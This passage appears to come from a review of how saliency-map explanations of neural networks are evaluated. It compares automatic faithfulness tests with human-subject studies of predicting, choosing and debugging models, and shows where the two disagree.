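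Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two maps in opposite orders. Sufficiency is how far the model's score falls when only the highlighted words remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is how far it falls when the highlighted words are removed, so higher is better. Suppose a classifier adds 0.6 to its score for "negative" if a review contains "dull" or "tedious" or both, and 0.3 if it contains "overlong", so a review with all three words scores 0.9. If a map highlights only "dull", keeping just that word lowers the score by 0.3, and removing it changes nothing because "tedious" is still there. If a map highlights only "overlong", keeping just that word lowers the score by 0.6, and removing it lowers the score by 0.3. The first map is better on sufficiency and the second is better on comprehensiveness.

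Neither measure is mistaken. Sufficiency tests whether the highlighted words are enough for the prediction, and comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on them. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the idea of faithfulness does not determine which of these a map should show, so the choice has to depend on how people will use the map.

They illustrate this with the legal duty of lenders in the United States to state the principal reasons for refusing someone credit. The rule is meant to discourage discrimination, which requires lenders to give their real reasons, and to help applicants improve by showing them where they fell short. Official guidance allows a lender to compare an applicant either with people who narrowly passed or with all applicants, and the two comparisons may well produce different reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to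 divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the factors, then naming those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting supports some of the choices behind this procedure and leaves others open. The result of Bilodeau and colleagues suggests that the stated reasons could also mislead applicants who want to improve. As the model f₂ shows, a factor can have a large share even though a small improvement in it would lower the applicant's chances.

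Tomsett and colleagues found that measures disagree in practice. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and compared four saliency methods and an edge detector. They ran the usual masking test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first, and a reversed test, which removes the lowest-ranked first and in which a good map should make the output fall slowly. The two tests ranked the methods in opposite orders. Gradient times input and SHAP did best when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first. When the lowest-ranked were removed first, a relative of LRP and the edge detector scored best, even though the edge detector does not use the network. An edge detector ranks large patches of even colour lowest, and replacing those with the average colour removes little that a network could use.

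The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if the methods come in the same order for every image and 0 if the order is random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest here was 0.48. The best method may really differ between images, so the variation may not be due to flaws in the measures. Either way, a method's average score is a poor guide to whether its map for a new image is accurate.

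Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one dataset, and they claim only that such measures can be unreliable, not that they always are. They also stress that reliability is necessary but not sufficient. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is consistent but wrong. They advise researchers to use several measures, and Sarpong and Commey recommend also reporting where the measures disagree. This is more honest than picking one measure, but a practitioner still has to decide which measure fits the task.

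### The case for tests without people

The tests are easier to run and repeat than experiments with people. A randomization test needs only a network and some images, and a masking test can cover thousands of texts overnight. Other researchers can rerun both and should get nearly the same numbers. Recruiting a few dozen radiologists takes months, which is too long to repeat for every new version of a method.

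People can also misjudge explanations. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that a striking picture can make people feel strongly that they understand a model, whether or not the picture is accurate, and that researchers who rely on looking at examples may pick the ones that suit them. They point out that Adebayo and colleagues reached most of their conclusions with two simple tools, randomization and a rank correlation. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, fear that false but convincing explanations will give people unsupported confidence in AI. Haufe and colleagues note that an expert may also reject a correct explanation if the model has found a real pattern that no expert knows about.

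This is a strong case against asking people whether they like an explanation, but a weaker one against measuring whether it helps them. A radiologist who is persuaded by a misleading map will make more mistakes, and the experimenter can count them. Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to rely less on intuition and more on numbers, but they also want controlled experiments with people for any method intended to inform people.

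They ask above all for claims that could turn out to be false. Their example is neurons that respond to one particular feature, such as curves. The claim that these neurons are "the foundation" of how a network functions is too vague to test. A better version predicts that disabling them will lower the network's accuracy. The best version predicts which images accuracy will fall on, what the drop will be proportional to, and what should happen instead if a rival hypothesis is true.

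The claim that saliency maps help developers understand a network is too vague to test. A testable version is that developers who see the maps will discover that the network relies on a watermark more often than developers who see only its predictions. A stronger version would add a group who see edge drawings, to check whether any picture of the input helps just as much.

The tests can substitute for such experiments only if methods with better scores also help people more. That has to be shown empirically, and no argument about what a good explanation should look like can establish it. Evidence from a neighbouring field is discouraging. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) examined automatic measures for explanations that describe how an input would have to change to alter the model's output. The measures agreed only weakly with people's ratings,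 and combining several of them did not reliably improve the predictions. But ratings are opinions, and a measure that fails to predict them could still predict who does a task well.

A direct study would score a number of saliency methods with a test, measure how much each method improves people's performance, and correlate the scores with the improvements. It would need many methods. With only ten, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, which is compatible with both no relationship and a very close one.

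## Whether explanations help people predict a model

Studies of whether explanations help people often ask them to predict what the model will do. A model's simulatability is how well a person can predict its output after seeing explanations. Someone who has worked out why a network called some photographs "junco" should be able to predict which new photographs it will call "junco", but merely finding the saliency maps convincing may not be enough to do so.

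The basic form of the task is forward simulation, in which people see an input and predict the model's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) also uses counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed asking people to work out the alteration themselves, which is harder to do on a large scale.

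### What a fair experiment needs

People can often predict a model's outputs without understanding the model. If a model that classifies cats and dogs is right 95% of the time, anyone who can tell a cat from a dog will predict 95% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal avoided this by choosing inputs on which the model was wrong half the time, so that naming the true label would score only 50%. People can also learn a good deal about a model from examples alone, so an experiment needs a control condition in which people see the same inputs and outputs without explanations.

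The explanations must not reveal the model's output. LIME's usual display includes a predicted probability, so anyone who sees it for the test input can read off the output. A map can also reveal the output, for example if it highlighted commas for one class and full stops for another. Researchers usually avoid this by explaining only the training examples and then testing people on new inputs without explanations. This is demanding because people have to infer a general rule from a handful of maps and remember it.

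Hase and Bansal also required people to make a prediction for every input. If people could skip the inputs to which a method's rules don't apply, a method that gives very narrow rules would look good.

### Predicting an image classifier

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested 64 people with a technical background on a VGG-16 network that could report any of 20 kinds of object in a photograph. Each participant predicted whether the network would report a cat in each of seven new photographs, and whether it would report a horse in each of seven others. Beside each new photograph, they saw 12 similar ones from the training set and the network's results for them. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps for those 12 examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were making a prediction about.

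Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time and those without maps 55.1% (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph in 14. Showing the network's numerical scores for each example did not significantly affect accuracy, and neither the maps nor the scores made people more confident.

Both groups scored below the 71% they would have got by always answering yes. The network classified ten of the 14 photographs as containing the animal, six correctly and four wrongly. The participants could not have known this in advance, but the network had also classified nine of the 12 examples beside each photograph as containing the animal.

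Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. Judging by the published averages, most of the benefit of the maps came from photographs in which the network had missed the animal. Participants' accuracy on those photographs rose from about 30% to 44%, still below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about particular kinds of error, partly because the test included no photographs in which the network had correctly reported no animal.

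The maps did change what people noticed. When participants were asked what the network was sensitive to, things that a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 83.9% of answers with maps and 54.6% without. The other answers concerned general properties such as colour, background and lighting. A network may well miss a cat because the photograph is too dark, and a map that scores individual pixels can't show this well.

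### Text and tables

Hase and Bansal ran 39 tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions for the same new inputs.

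The experiment compared five kinds of explanation, of which only LIME is a standard saliency method. Anchor gives a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction rarely changes. A third method edits the input step by step until the prediction flips, a fourth shows the most similar known example, and the fifth combines the other four.

With LIME, accuracy on the census records rose by 11.25 percentage points, from an average of about 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20 points. On the film reviews, it rose by 0.99 points, with an interval of about −9 to 11. LIME may still help with text, but any benefit was too small or too variable to detect with this many people.

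The method that shows a similar example produced the only other clear gain, 9.53 points in the counterfactual test. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, grouping the same responses first by type of data and then by type of test. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 20 would look significant by chance, so either gain might be a fluke.

Maps plausibly help more with tables than with text. Every census record has the same columns, so a participant who learns that education matters a lot to the model's prediction for one person can apply that to the next. A film review may share few important words with the reviews a participant has studied.

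One of the sentences shows how LIME can fail. The model classified it as positive, but switched to negative after several words were changed, and participants had to predict this second output. LIME had given its five selected words weights below 0.04, compared with a baseline of 0.91, so participants could not tell from the explanation that changing them would matter. Across all the methods, only seven of 13 responses to this sentence were correct.

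Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for the prediction. These ratings did not detectably predict whether participants then answered correctly. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy between −2.9 and 5.2 points. The combined explanations were among the highest rated, but they did not clearly help.

Participants made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement may have come from studying the same examples twice. Colin, Fel and colleagues raise this objection, and in their own experiment, described below, they give each participant only one condition. The effect of repeated study was probably small here, since accuracy on the census records rose by only 0.33 points with the combined explanations and 1.68 with similar examples.

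### Editing a text to change the prediction

To predict a model's output, people have to weigh all the evidence in an input. Someone might know that a certain word makes a model more likely to call a hotel review fake, but not whether it outweighs the rest of the text. So in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) also asked people to edit reviews to make a model less confident in its prediction.

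The models had learned to tell genuine reviews from fake ones. A linear model was right 87.8% of the time and BERT 89.8%. People are right only about 60% of the time, so participants had few preconceptions to rely on. In each training round, participants guessed the model's answer and then had up to three minutes to edit the review, while the display updated the model's confidence and the highlighted words. They could not change the experience the review described. After every two training reviews, they did the same with a test review that had no highlights.

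For the linear model, the highlights came directly from the weights it gave to words, so they could hardly have been more faithful. The results were as follows:

| | No explanation | Model's own word weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the model | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Predictions flipped by editing, in training | 8.2% | 36.7% |
| Predictions flipped by editing, in the test | 15.0% | 16.0% |
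| Average fall in confidence, in the test | 5.9 points | 8.9 points |

The highlights helped people a great deal while they were visible. Once the highlights were gone, people could still lower the model's confidence more than the control group could, but they flipped hardly any more predictions and were barely better at predicting the model. A faithful explanation can therefore help someone change an output while it is visible but teach them little about what the model will do.

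Neither LIME nor integrated gradients helped people lower BERT's confidence more than the control group did. Arora and colleagues also trained a linear model to imitate BERT, and participants who saw its word weights and a list of its strongest cue words were significantly better at manipulating BERT. The linear model only approximates BERT, but its weights are the same for every review, so people can carry them over to the next one. LIME and integrated gradients score the words of one review at a time, so readers have to find the pattern themselves. Alqaraawi and colleagues reached a similar view about explanations for images, and suggested combining saliency maps with information about the network's overall behaviour.

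### What 68 studies found

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps for images, collected up to February 2024. Of these, 47 compared people who saw maps with people who got no explanation. Among the 47, 33 found null effects, 26 found benefits and 14 found harm. These counts overlap because a study could find, for example, a benefit on some images and harm on others.

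These counts are a rough guide. A benefit in a single condition counts as much as a benefit in every condition, and a small experiment may miss a real effect. The review also did not exclude weak studies, and only about half of the 68 reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. Müller warns against reading too much into the percentages and concentrates on what the results depended on.

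Whether maps helped people depended most on the task. Maps were most useful when people needed to know where in an image the network's evidence came from, such as when looking for a bias. No study found consistent benefits for predicting the network's output, and several found that the result depended on why the output was hard to predict. Maps rarely helped people classify images themselves, except as a teaching aid. People who saw maps while learning to tell similar species apart did better later, when the maps were no longer shown.

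The effect of the maps also depended on whether the network was right. They mostly helped with tasks about the network when its prediction was wrong, but helped with tasks about the image only when it was right, and could otherwise lead people to repeat its mistakes. In one of the medical studies, maps led doctors to diagnose a disease in images of healthy patients. In a study of experienced chess players choosing moves, one kind of map helped and two others made them play worse.

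The choice of saliency method and the quality of the maps both mattered less than one might expect. For example, when people estimated ages from photographs of faces, they did about as well with distorted maps as with normal ones. If people do equally well with good and bad maps, a test that distinguishes them cannot predict how well people will do. But the maps helped people little on that task, so their quality had little chance to affect the results.

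### Localization scores and human accuracy

Fourteen of the 68 studies compared people's performance with automatic scores, and Müller reports that the two typically diverge. One of these is *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), who tested 320 laypeople and 11 experts.

Participants saw a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 network had given it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Someone who knows birds can do this without learning anything about the network, so the experiment measures how useful a map is for checking a label, not how well it helps people predict the network (simulatability).

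Some participants saw only the confidence score. Others also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for a limited set of pixels that keeps the class score as high as possible. A third kind of heatmap came from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a photograph without using the classifier. The remaining participants saw the three training photographs of the predicted class most similar to the image. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP were dropped after a pilot study because their maps were too noisy to be useful.

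The test mixed easy and hard photographs with some that the researchers had altered imperceptibly to fool the network. Average accuracy was:

| What participants saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
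| Confidence and similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with extremal perturbation or the similar photographs than with the confidence score alone.

Heatmaps appeared more helpful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. Accuracy was then 84.8% with confidence scores alone and up to 88.8% with a heatmap. But heatmaps made without the classifier also did well, so people may have benefited from having the object pointed out rather than from an explanation of the network.

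Nguyen and colleagues then correlated human accuracy with three automatic scores that compare a map with a box someone drew around the object. The pointing game checks whether the map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box. Intersection over union is the area shared by the box and the map's bright region, divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The third score counts a map as correct if a box around its bright region has an intersection over union above 0.5 with the human-drawn box.

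For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with human accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. Even the highest accounts for only about 5% of the variance. In the other cases (Grad-CAM on dogs, and extremal perturbation on both sets of photographs), the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

Some of this weakness may come from the way the study measured accuracy. Each combination of photograph and map could have as few as two viewers, and averages over so few people are noisy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. The network had also classified every photograph in this analysis correctly, so the right answer was always to accept the label, and a map that made people accept every label would have looked ideal. Finally, the correlations compare photographs within one method, but a developer choosing a method needs to know whether the methods with higher scores help people more.

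The study correlated only localization scores with human accuracy and did not include masking or randomization tests. It does contain one relevant case, Grad-CAM, which Nguyen and colleagues chose partly because it had passed the parameter randomization test. On their full set of ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 0.14 percentage points over the confidence score alone.

The expert study was much smaller. Five experts with Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and six with similar photographs averaged 76.7%. No experts worked without explanations, so the study can't show whether either kind helped.

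### Masking scores and human accuracy

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) come closer to the study needed to answer this question. They recruited 1,150 people online, compared six saliency methods on three tasks, and measured how well participants learned to predict a network. After screening, about 240 people remained per task, or roughly 30 per condition.

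In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. Some participants saw a saliency map with each of the first five images. A control group saw no maps, and another group saw maps that highlighted visually striking areas and did not depend on the network. No group saw maps for the seven new images.

For a method that people have studied over K examples, the measure of usefulness is

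Utility-K = P(prediction matches the network, with maps) / P(prediction matches the network, without maps)

and the overall utility summarises this ratio over the three rounds. In the first task, for example, people with Grad-CAM were right 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time, and those without maps 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, which gives a utility of 1.34. A utility of 1 means that the maps made no difference.

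The first task used a network that told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, a network distinguished two families of leaves that laypeople cannot tell apart by shape. The third used red foxes and kit foxes, two ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50 network often confuses. The utilities were as follows, with statistically significant improvements in bold:

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
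|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Maps that ignore the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Maps helped on the first two tasks but not on the fox task. SmoothGrad was the only method with a significant benefit on both, and the best method changed from task to task. Colin and colleagues suggest that the best method depends on the size of the features the network uses. Grad-CAM's coarse maps can show that a network relies on a patch of snow, which a gradient map breaks up into specks. But the network for leaves seems to rely on fine details such as veins and edges, and the gradient's finer maps are better suited to these.

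They compared these results with scores from deletion, a masking test that removes pixels step by step. The relation between deletion scores and utility was weak and possibly negative. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful on the two tasks where maps helped. Two other measures of faithfulness predicted utility no better.

This is the most direct evidence so far that good masking scores do not predict usefulness, but it covers only six methods for each task. With so few, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the experiment can rule out a near-perfect relation between masking scores and usefulness but not a moderate one. The participants were laypeople who spent five to eight minutes on the task, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the best method for a novice may not be the best for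 an expert.

The comparison did not include a randomization test, but the table allows a rough check using the two methods that clearly passed Adebayo and colleagues' original tests, the gradient and Grad-CAM. On huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM was the most useful of the six methods and the gradient tied for the least useful. On foxes, neither helped. So passing did not distinguish useful maps from useless ones, at least if both methods would also pass on these networks. We don't know whether failing would have been more informative, because the experiment included neither guided backpropagation nor any other method that had clearly failed.

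### Knowing where but not what

Colin and colleagues looked for a possible explanation for the failure on foxes. They first considered complexity, which they estimated from each map's compressed file size. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but the maps for foxes were no more complex than the others.

They then proposed that a map shows which parts of an image the network uses, but not which features of those parts it responds to. If a map highlights the ears in pictures of both kinds of fox, people still don't know whether the network responds to the ears' length, shape or colour. To test this, they cut out the regions that each method ranked highest and used a measure of visual similarity to compare the regions from one class with those from the other.

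The maps were less useful when these regions were more similar. Across the 18 combinations of method and task, the correlation between similarity and utility in the published figures is −0.76. This is much stronger than any correlation found for faithfulness, but much of it comes from differences between only three tasks, which also used different networks and kinds of image.

The result for integrated gradients on leaves doesn't fit their suggestion that maps stop helping above a certain similarity. The similarity was 0.411, slightly higher than for any method on foxes, yet these maps significantly improved people's predictions. Similarity may well partly explain whether maps help, but no single threshold separates the maps that helped from those that didn't.

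Automatic scores also don't depend on how the map is displayed. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether Grad-CAM maps matched the object in a photograph. The answers depended on whether the map was shown as a heatmap, contour lines or a mask that showed only the pixels above a threshold. People were also more willing to accept a map that covered too much of the object's surroundings than one that covered too little of the object. Judging such a match is not the same as predicting a network, but the results suggest that two displays of the same numbers could differ in usefulness despite identical test scores.

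### A student model in place of a person

Experiments with people are expensive, and most participants see too few examples to learn much. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, replace the person with a second model. (This is a different paper from the one on hiding pronouns from attention maps.) A "student" model learns to imitate the "teacher", the model that the explanations are about. The value of an explanation method is how much better the student imitates the teacher when its training examples include explanations. The measure is simulation accuracy,

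A = share of new inputs x for which f_S(x) = f_T(x)

where f_S(x) is the student's prediction and f_T(x) is the teacher's. If the student agrees with the teacher on 91.5% of new texts after ordinary training and on 93.9% after training with explanations, the explanations are worth 2.4 points.

The student gets no explanations during the test, so a method cannot succeed just by encoding the answer. This is an advantage over Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment that used attention weights as guides, where the small network also received the weights for the test texts.

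In the main experiment, the teacher was a BERT model that classified film reviews with 93.5% accuracy. Each explanation marked the 10% of words that a method ranked highest. Pruthi and colleagues taught the students to use these marks in two ways. One used a penalty to push the student's attention towards the marked words. The other gave the student the extra task of predicting which words the explanation had marked.

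Attention did best overall. These are the simulation accuracies of a BERT student trained with the attention penalty:

| Explanation | 1,000 training examples | 2,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| Code for the label | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 95.2% |

The "code for the label" marked the first 10% of the words if the teacher's prediction was positive and the next 10% if it was negative. It contained no information about why the teacher made that prediction, and it made the student worse.

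Attention's advantage probably didn't come only from students learning through their own attention, because it also did well when students had to predict the marked words instead, even for an LSTM student that had no attention layer. With 4,000 examples, the LSTM student's accuracy was 71.1% without explanations, 75.8% with random words, 77.4% with the code and 78.1% with attention. The gains from random words and the code were not statistically significant, but they suggest that the extra task alone may sometimes help a student. With 8,000 examples, attention was again clearly ahead.

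This result is compatible with Jain and Wallace. Attention weights can help a student because they tend to be highest on words that matter in film reviews generally, even if different weights would have given the same prediction for a particular review. The student measure shows that the explanations carry useful information about the teacher's behaviour, but it does not show that each explanation is faithful to the prediction it accompanies.

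Unlike a person, a student model can train on thousands of examples without forgetting them, and it isn't swayed by how sensible an explanation looks. Pruthi and colleagues also showed that the measure responds to explanation quality in at least one simple case. Student models learned more when people had marked the words that justified a label, and they learned less as the researchers erased more of those marks.

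But the students' rankings of the methods agreed only moderately across different students and ways of training them, with an average rank correlation of 0.52. They agreed even less with the rankings from two masking measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, with an average correlation of 0.39. LIME came first on both masking measures but was one of the least helpful methods for the students.

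People also learn differently from student models. The BERT student needed 1,000 marked reviews to gain 2.4 points from attention, and nobody debugging a model will study that many maps. People also have knowledge that a student lacks, so they may learn more from a single map if it reminds them of something they know, or less if it plausibly confirms what they already believed. A student model can show that a set of explanations contains something to learn, but not that a person would learn it from the number of examples they are likely to see.

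Pruthi and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict a model, using 30 crowdworkers. Each read 60 film reviews, 40 of them with explanations, and predicted the teacher model's output for the other 20. The teacher was wrong on half of the reviews, so recognising a review's sentiment was not enough to predict its output. Average accuracy was 69% with attention, 68% with LIME and 75% with randomly marked words. These differences were not statistically significant, and with about ten people per group, only a large advantage would have been significant. The experiment therefore does not show whether attention helps people, and it does not support using the student models' ranking of explanations to predict which ones will help people.

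## Whether explanations help people choose and repair models

A developer who can predict a network's outputs may still need to decide whether to release it, which of two networks to use, or which training images to replace. Adebayo and colleagues had debugging in mind when they proposed the randomization tests in 2018, and some of them later tested whether saliency maps help with it.

### Which bugs the maps revealed

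*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts bugs by where they arise. Data bugs are faults in the training examples, such as wrong labels or a background that predicts the label. Model bugs are faults in the network, such as a programming error that overwrites learned weights with random ones. Test-time bugs arise when a network receives inputs unlike its training data. The team planted bugs of all three kinds and examined them with about 15 saliency methods.

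To create one data bug, researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures correctly labeled 97% of the backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had learned to rely on the background. The researchers used structural similarity (SSIM) to compare each method's saliency maps with two ideal maps. The first assigns all importance to the background and none to the animal, and 13 of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it. The second weights the first by the method's own map of the empty background, and every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against it.

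The higher scores are less impressive than they look, because an edge detector would probably do well too. It would draw much the same bamboo with or without a dog in front of it. VarGrad, a relative of SmoothGrad that measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image, scored 0.98 on this comparison and 0.075 on the other. The scores also cover only the faulty network, so they can't show whether the maps responded to the network's use of the shortcut or just to the bamboo in the image.

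The maps did not help identify mislabeled training images. The team flipped the labels of 10% of the training images and compared the maps of those images with maps from a network trained on the right labels. The maps were similar, with SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction, did better. A developer checking the training images in the order given by influence functions would have had to check 11% of the set, on average, to reach a given wrong label, compared with about 50% in random order.

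The test for the model bug repeated cascading randomization on VGG-16, and guided backpropagation and related methods failed as before. For the test-time bug, the team compared maps of a piece of clothing from a network trained on clothes with maps from networks trained on other things. The gradient maps from the clothing network and VGG-16, which was trained on ordinary photographs, had an SSIM of 0.57 but a rank correlation of about zero. Someone judging by eye might not notice that the VGG-16 map came from the wrong network.

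### How people judged faulty networks

In the same study, 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog classifiers. They saw photographs, the network's breed predictions, and saliency maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, then rated how ready the network was for sale on a scale from 1 to 5.

Participants firmly rejected a network trained on random labels and one with a random output layer, but they did so because the predicted breeds were wrong. They were less sure about a network that had learned to recognise each breed by its background. Its median ratings were 2 with the gradient, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network. Most participants said the maps highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended the network.

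This network is the most informative case, because it presumably named most of the breeds correctly. But the photographs could also have made participants suspicious, since every beagle stood in a canyon and every pug on a highway. No group judged the networks without maps, so the study can't show how much the maps contributed to the lower ratings.

### A fault that nobody suspects

A developer who suspects that a network relies on bamboo can check the saliency maps for pictures that contain bamboo. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the developer has no such suspicion. Their networks estimated children's stage of development from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis or recognised dog breeds. The team added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background)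 to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

For tagged hand X-rays, the maps from faulty networks had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.65 to 0.81 with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. For the blurred background, the highest score was 0.21, possibly in part because blur has no outline that could show up in a map.

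The maps also highlighted the tag when the network did not use it. For sound networks, the SSIM between their maps and the tag-only map was still between 0.46 and 0.61. Clark and colleagues later found similar false alarms with watermarks.

A developer who doesn't know about the tag might look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from faulty and sound networks on such images and concluded that the maps would not clearly reveal the fault. For three of the four methods, the SSIM between the two networks' maps was 0.35 to 0.39 on the hand X-rays, a weak resemblance by the team's own rule of thumb. So the maps differed, but maps from two sound networks might differ as much, and a developer with one network has nothing to compare its maps with.

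The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate dog classifiers for release. Some participants knew that the network might rely on a spurious signal and others did not. Besides SmoothGrad and influence functions, the study included TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as "hospital tag". The median ratings were:

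| Explanation | Sound network, not warned | Faulty network, not warned | Sound network, warned | Faulty network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had a warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty network. Among people who had no warning, SmoothGrad lowered the rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3 and did not lower the rating of the sound one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so a company that received this rating would not know whether to release the network.

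### Comparison with the randomization test

The two debugging studies allow a comparison with the 2018 results for four methods. In this table, the background column is the SSIM with the simpler ideal map from 2020. The tag columns are calculated from the 2022 results and show how much more the maps resembled the tag-only map when the network used the tag than when it did not:

| Method | Randomization test | Background | Tag, hands | Tag, knees | Tag, dogs |
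|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| SmoothGrad | Among the better methods | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | Depends on the signs | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Guided backpropagation | Failed | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Passing the randomization test did not predict success here. Guided backpropagation was only slightly worse than the gradient on the background, and its maps separated faulty from sound networks better than the gradient's did on all three datasets. This may be because its maps do depend on the early filters, and a network that relies on the tag may develop early filters that respond to it.

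Guided backpropagation is still not a good choice. On the hand, knee and dog images, its maps of sound networks resembled the tag-only map more closely than other methods' maps did, so a developer looking at a single network would be most likely to get a false alarm from it. Some of the differences in the table are too small to mean much, but the results suggest that ignoring the last layers, which prevents a method from detecting random weights there, matters less for detecting a tag.

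Neither the 2020 nor the 2022 study shows whether people would have done worse with a saliency method that fails the randomization tests. Adebayo and colleagues used those tests to narrow down the methods for the 2020 study, and the only saliency method tested in the 2022 study was SmoothGrad.

### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that SSIM is a poor measure of whether a map reveals a fault. They invented ideal maps for networks that tell hearts from ovals, including some networks that rely on a stripe. On the measure for known signals, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and maps of pure noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had found an SSIM near zero for pairs of random images, so this weakness may depend on the kind of map, but the numbers above still call for caution.

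Their alternative is to train a program to tell from one explanation whether a network is faulty. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple shapes, used 70 of each to train the program, and tested it on the rest. Given heatmaps, the program was right 80% of the time when the signal was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, where guessing would give 50%. On images of the affected class without the signal, it was right 84% of the time for the square, 90% for the stripe and 86% for noise.

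These maps therefore contained a warning even when the signal was absent, though Cardozo and colleagues think people often can't see it. But the program had been trained on 70 networks with the same fault, along with the right answers, so the signal was not really unknown. A developer who has one network and doesn't know what is wrong with it has had no such training.

### Choosing between two networks

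Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave two tasks to 42 people with machine learning experience. In the first, participants compared two networks meant to detect buses and trains. One had learned from images in which cars, vans and trucks had the positive label, so it mostly detected cars. After studying 32 examples, participants chose the better network for three deployment scenarios and for each of 12 new images. In the second, they predicted whether blurring a large part of an image would change a network's answer.

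Some participants saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. Others saw "oracle" maps, which the researchers drew to give the answers away. In the choice between networks, comparing the two oracle maps always pointed to the right answer. Average accuracy was:

| Maps | Choosing a network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
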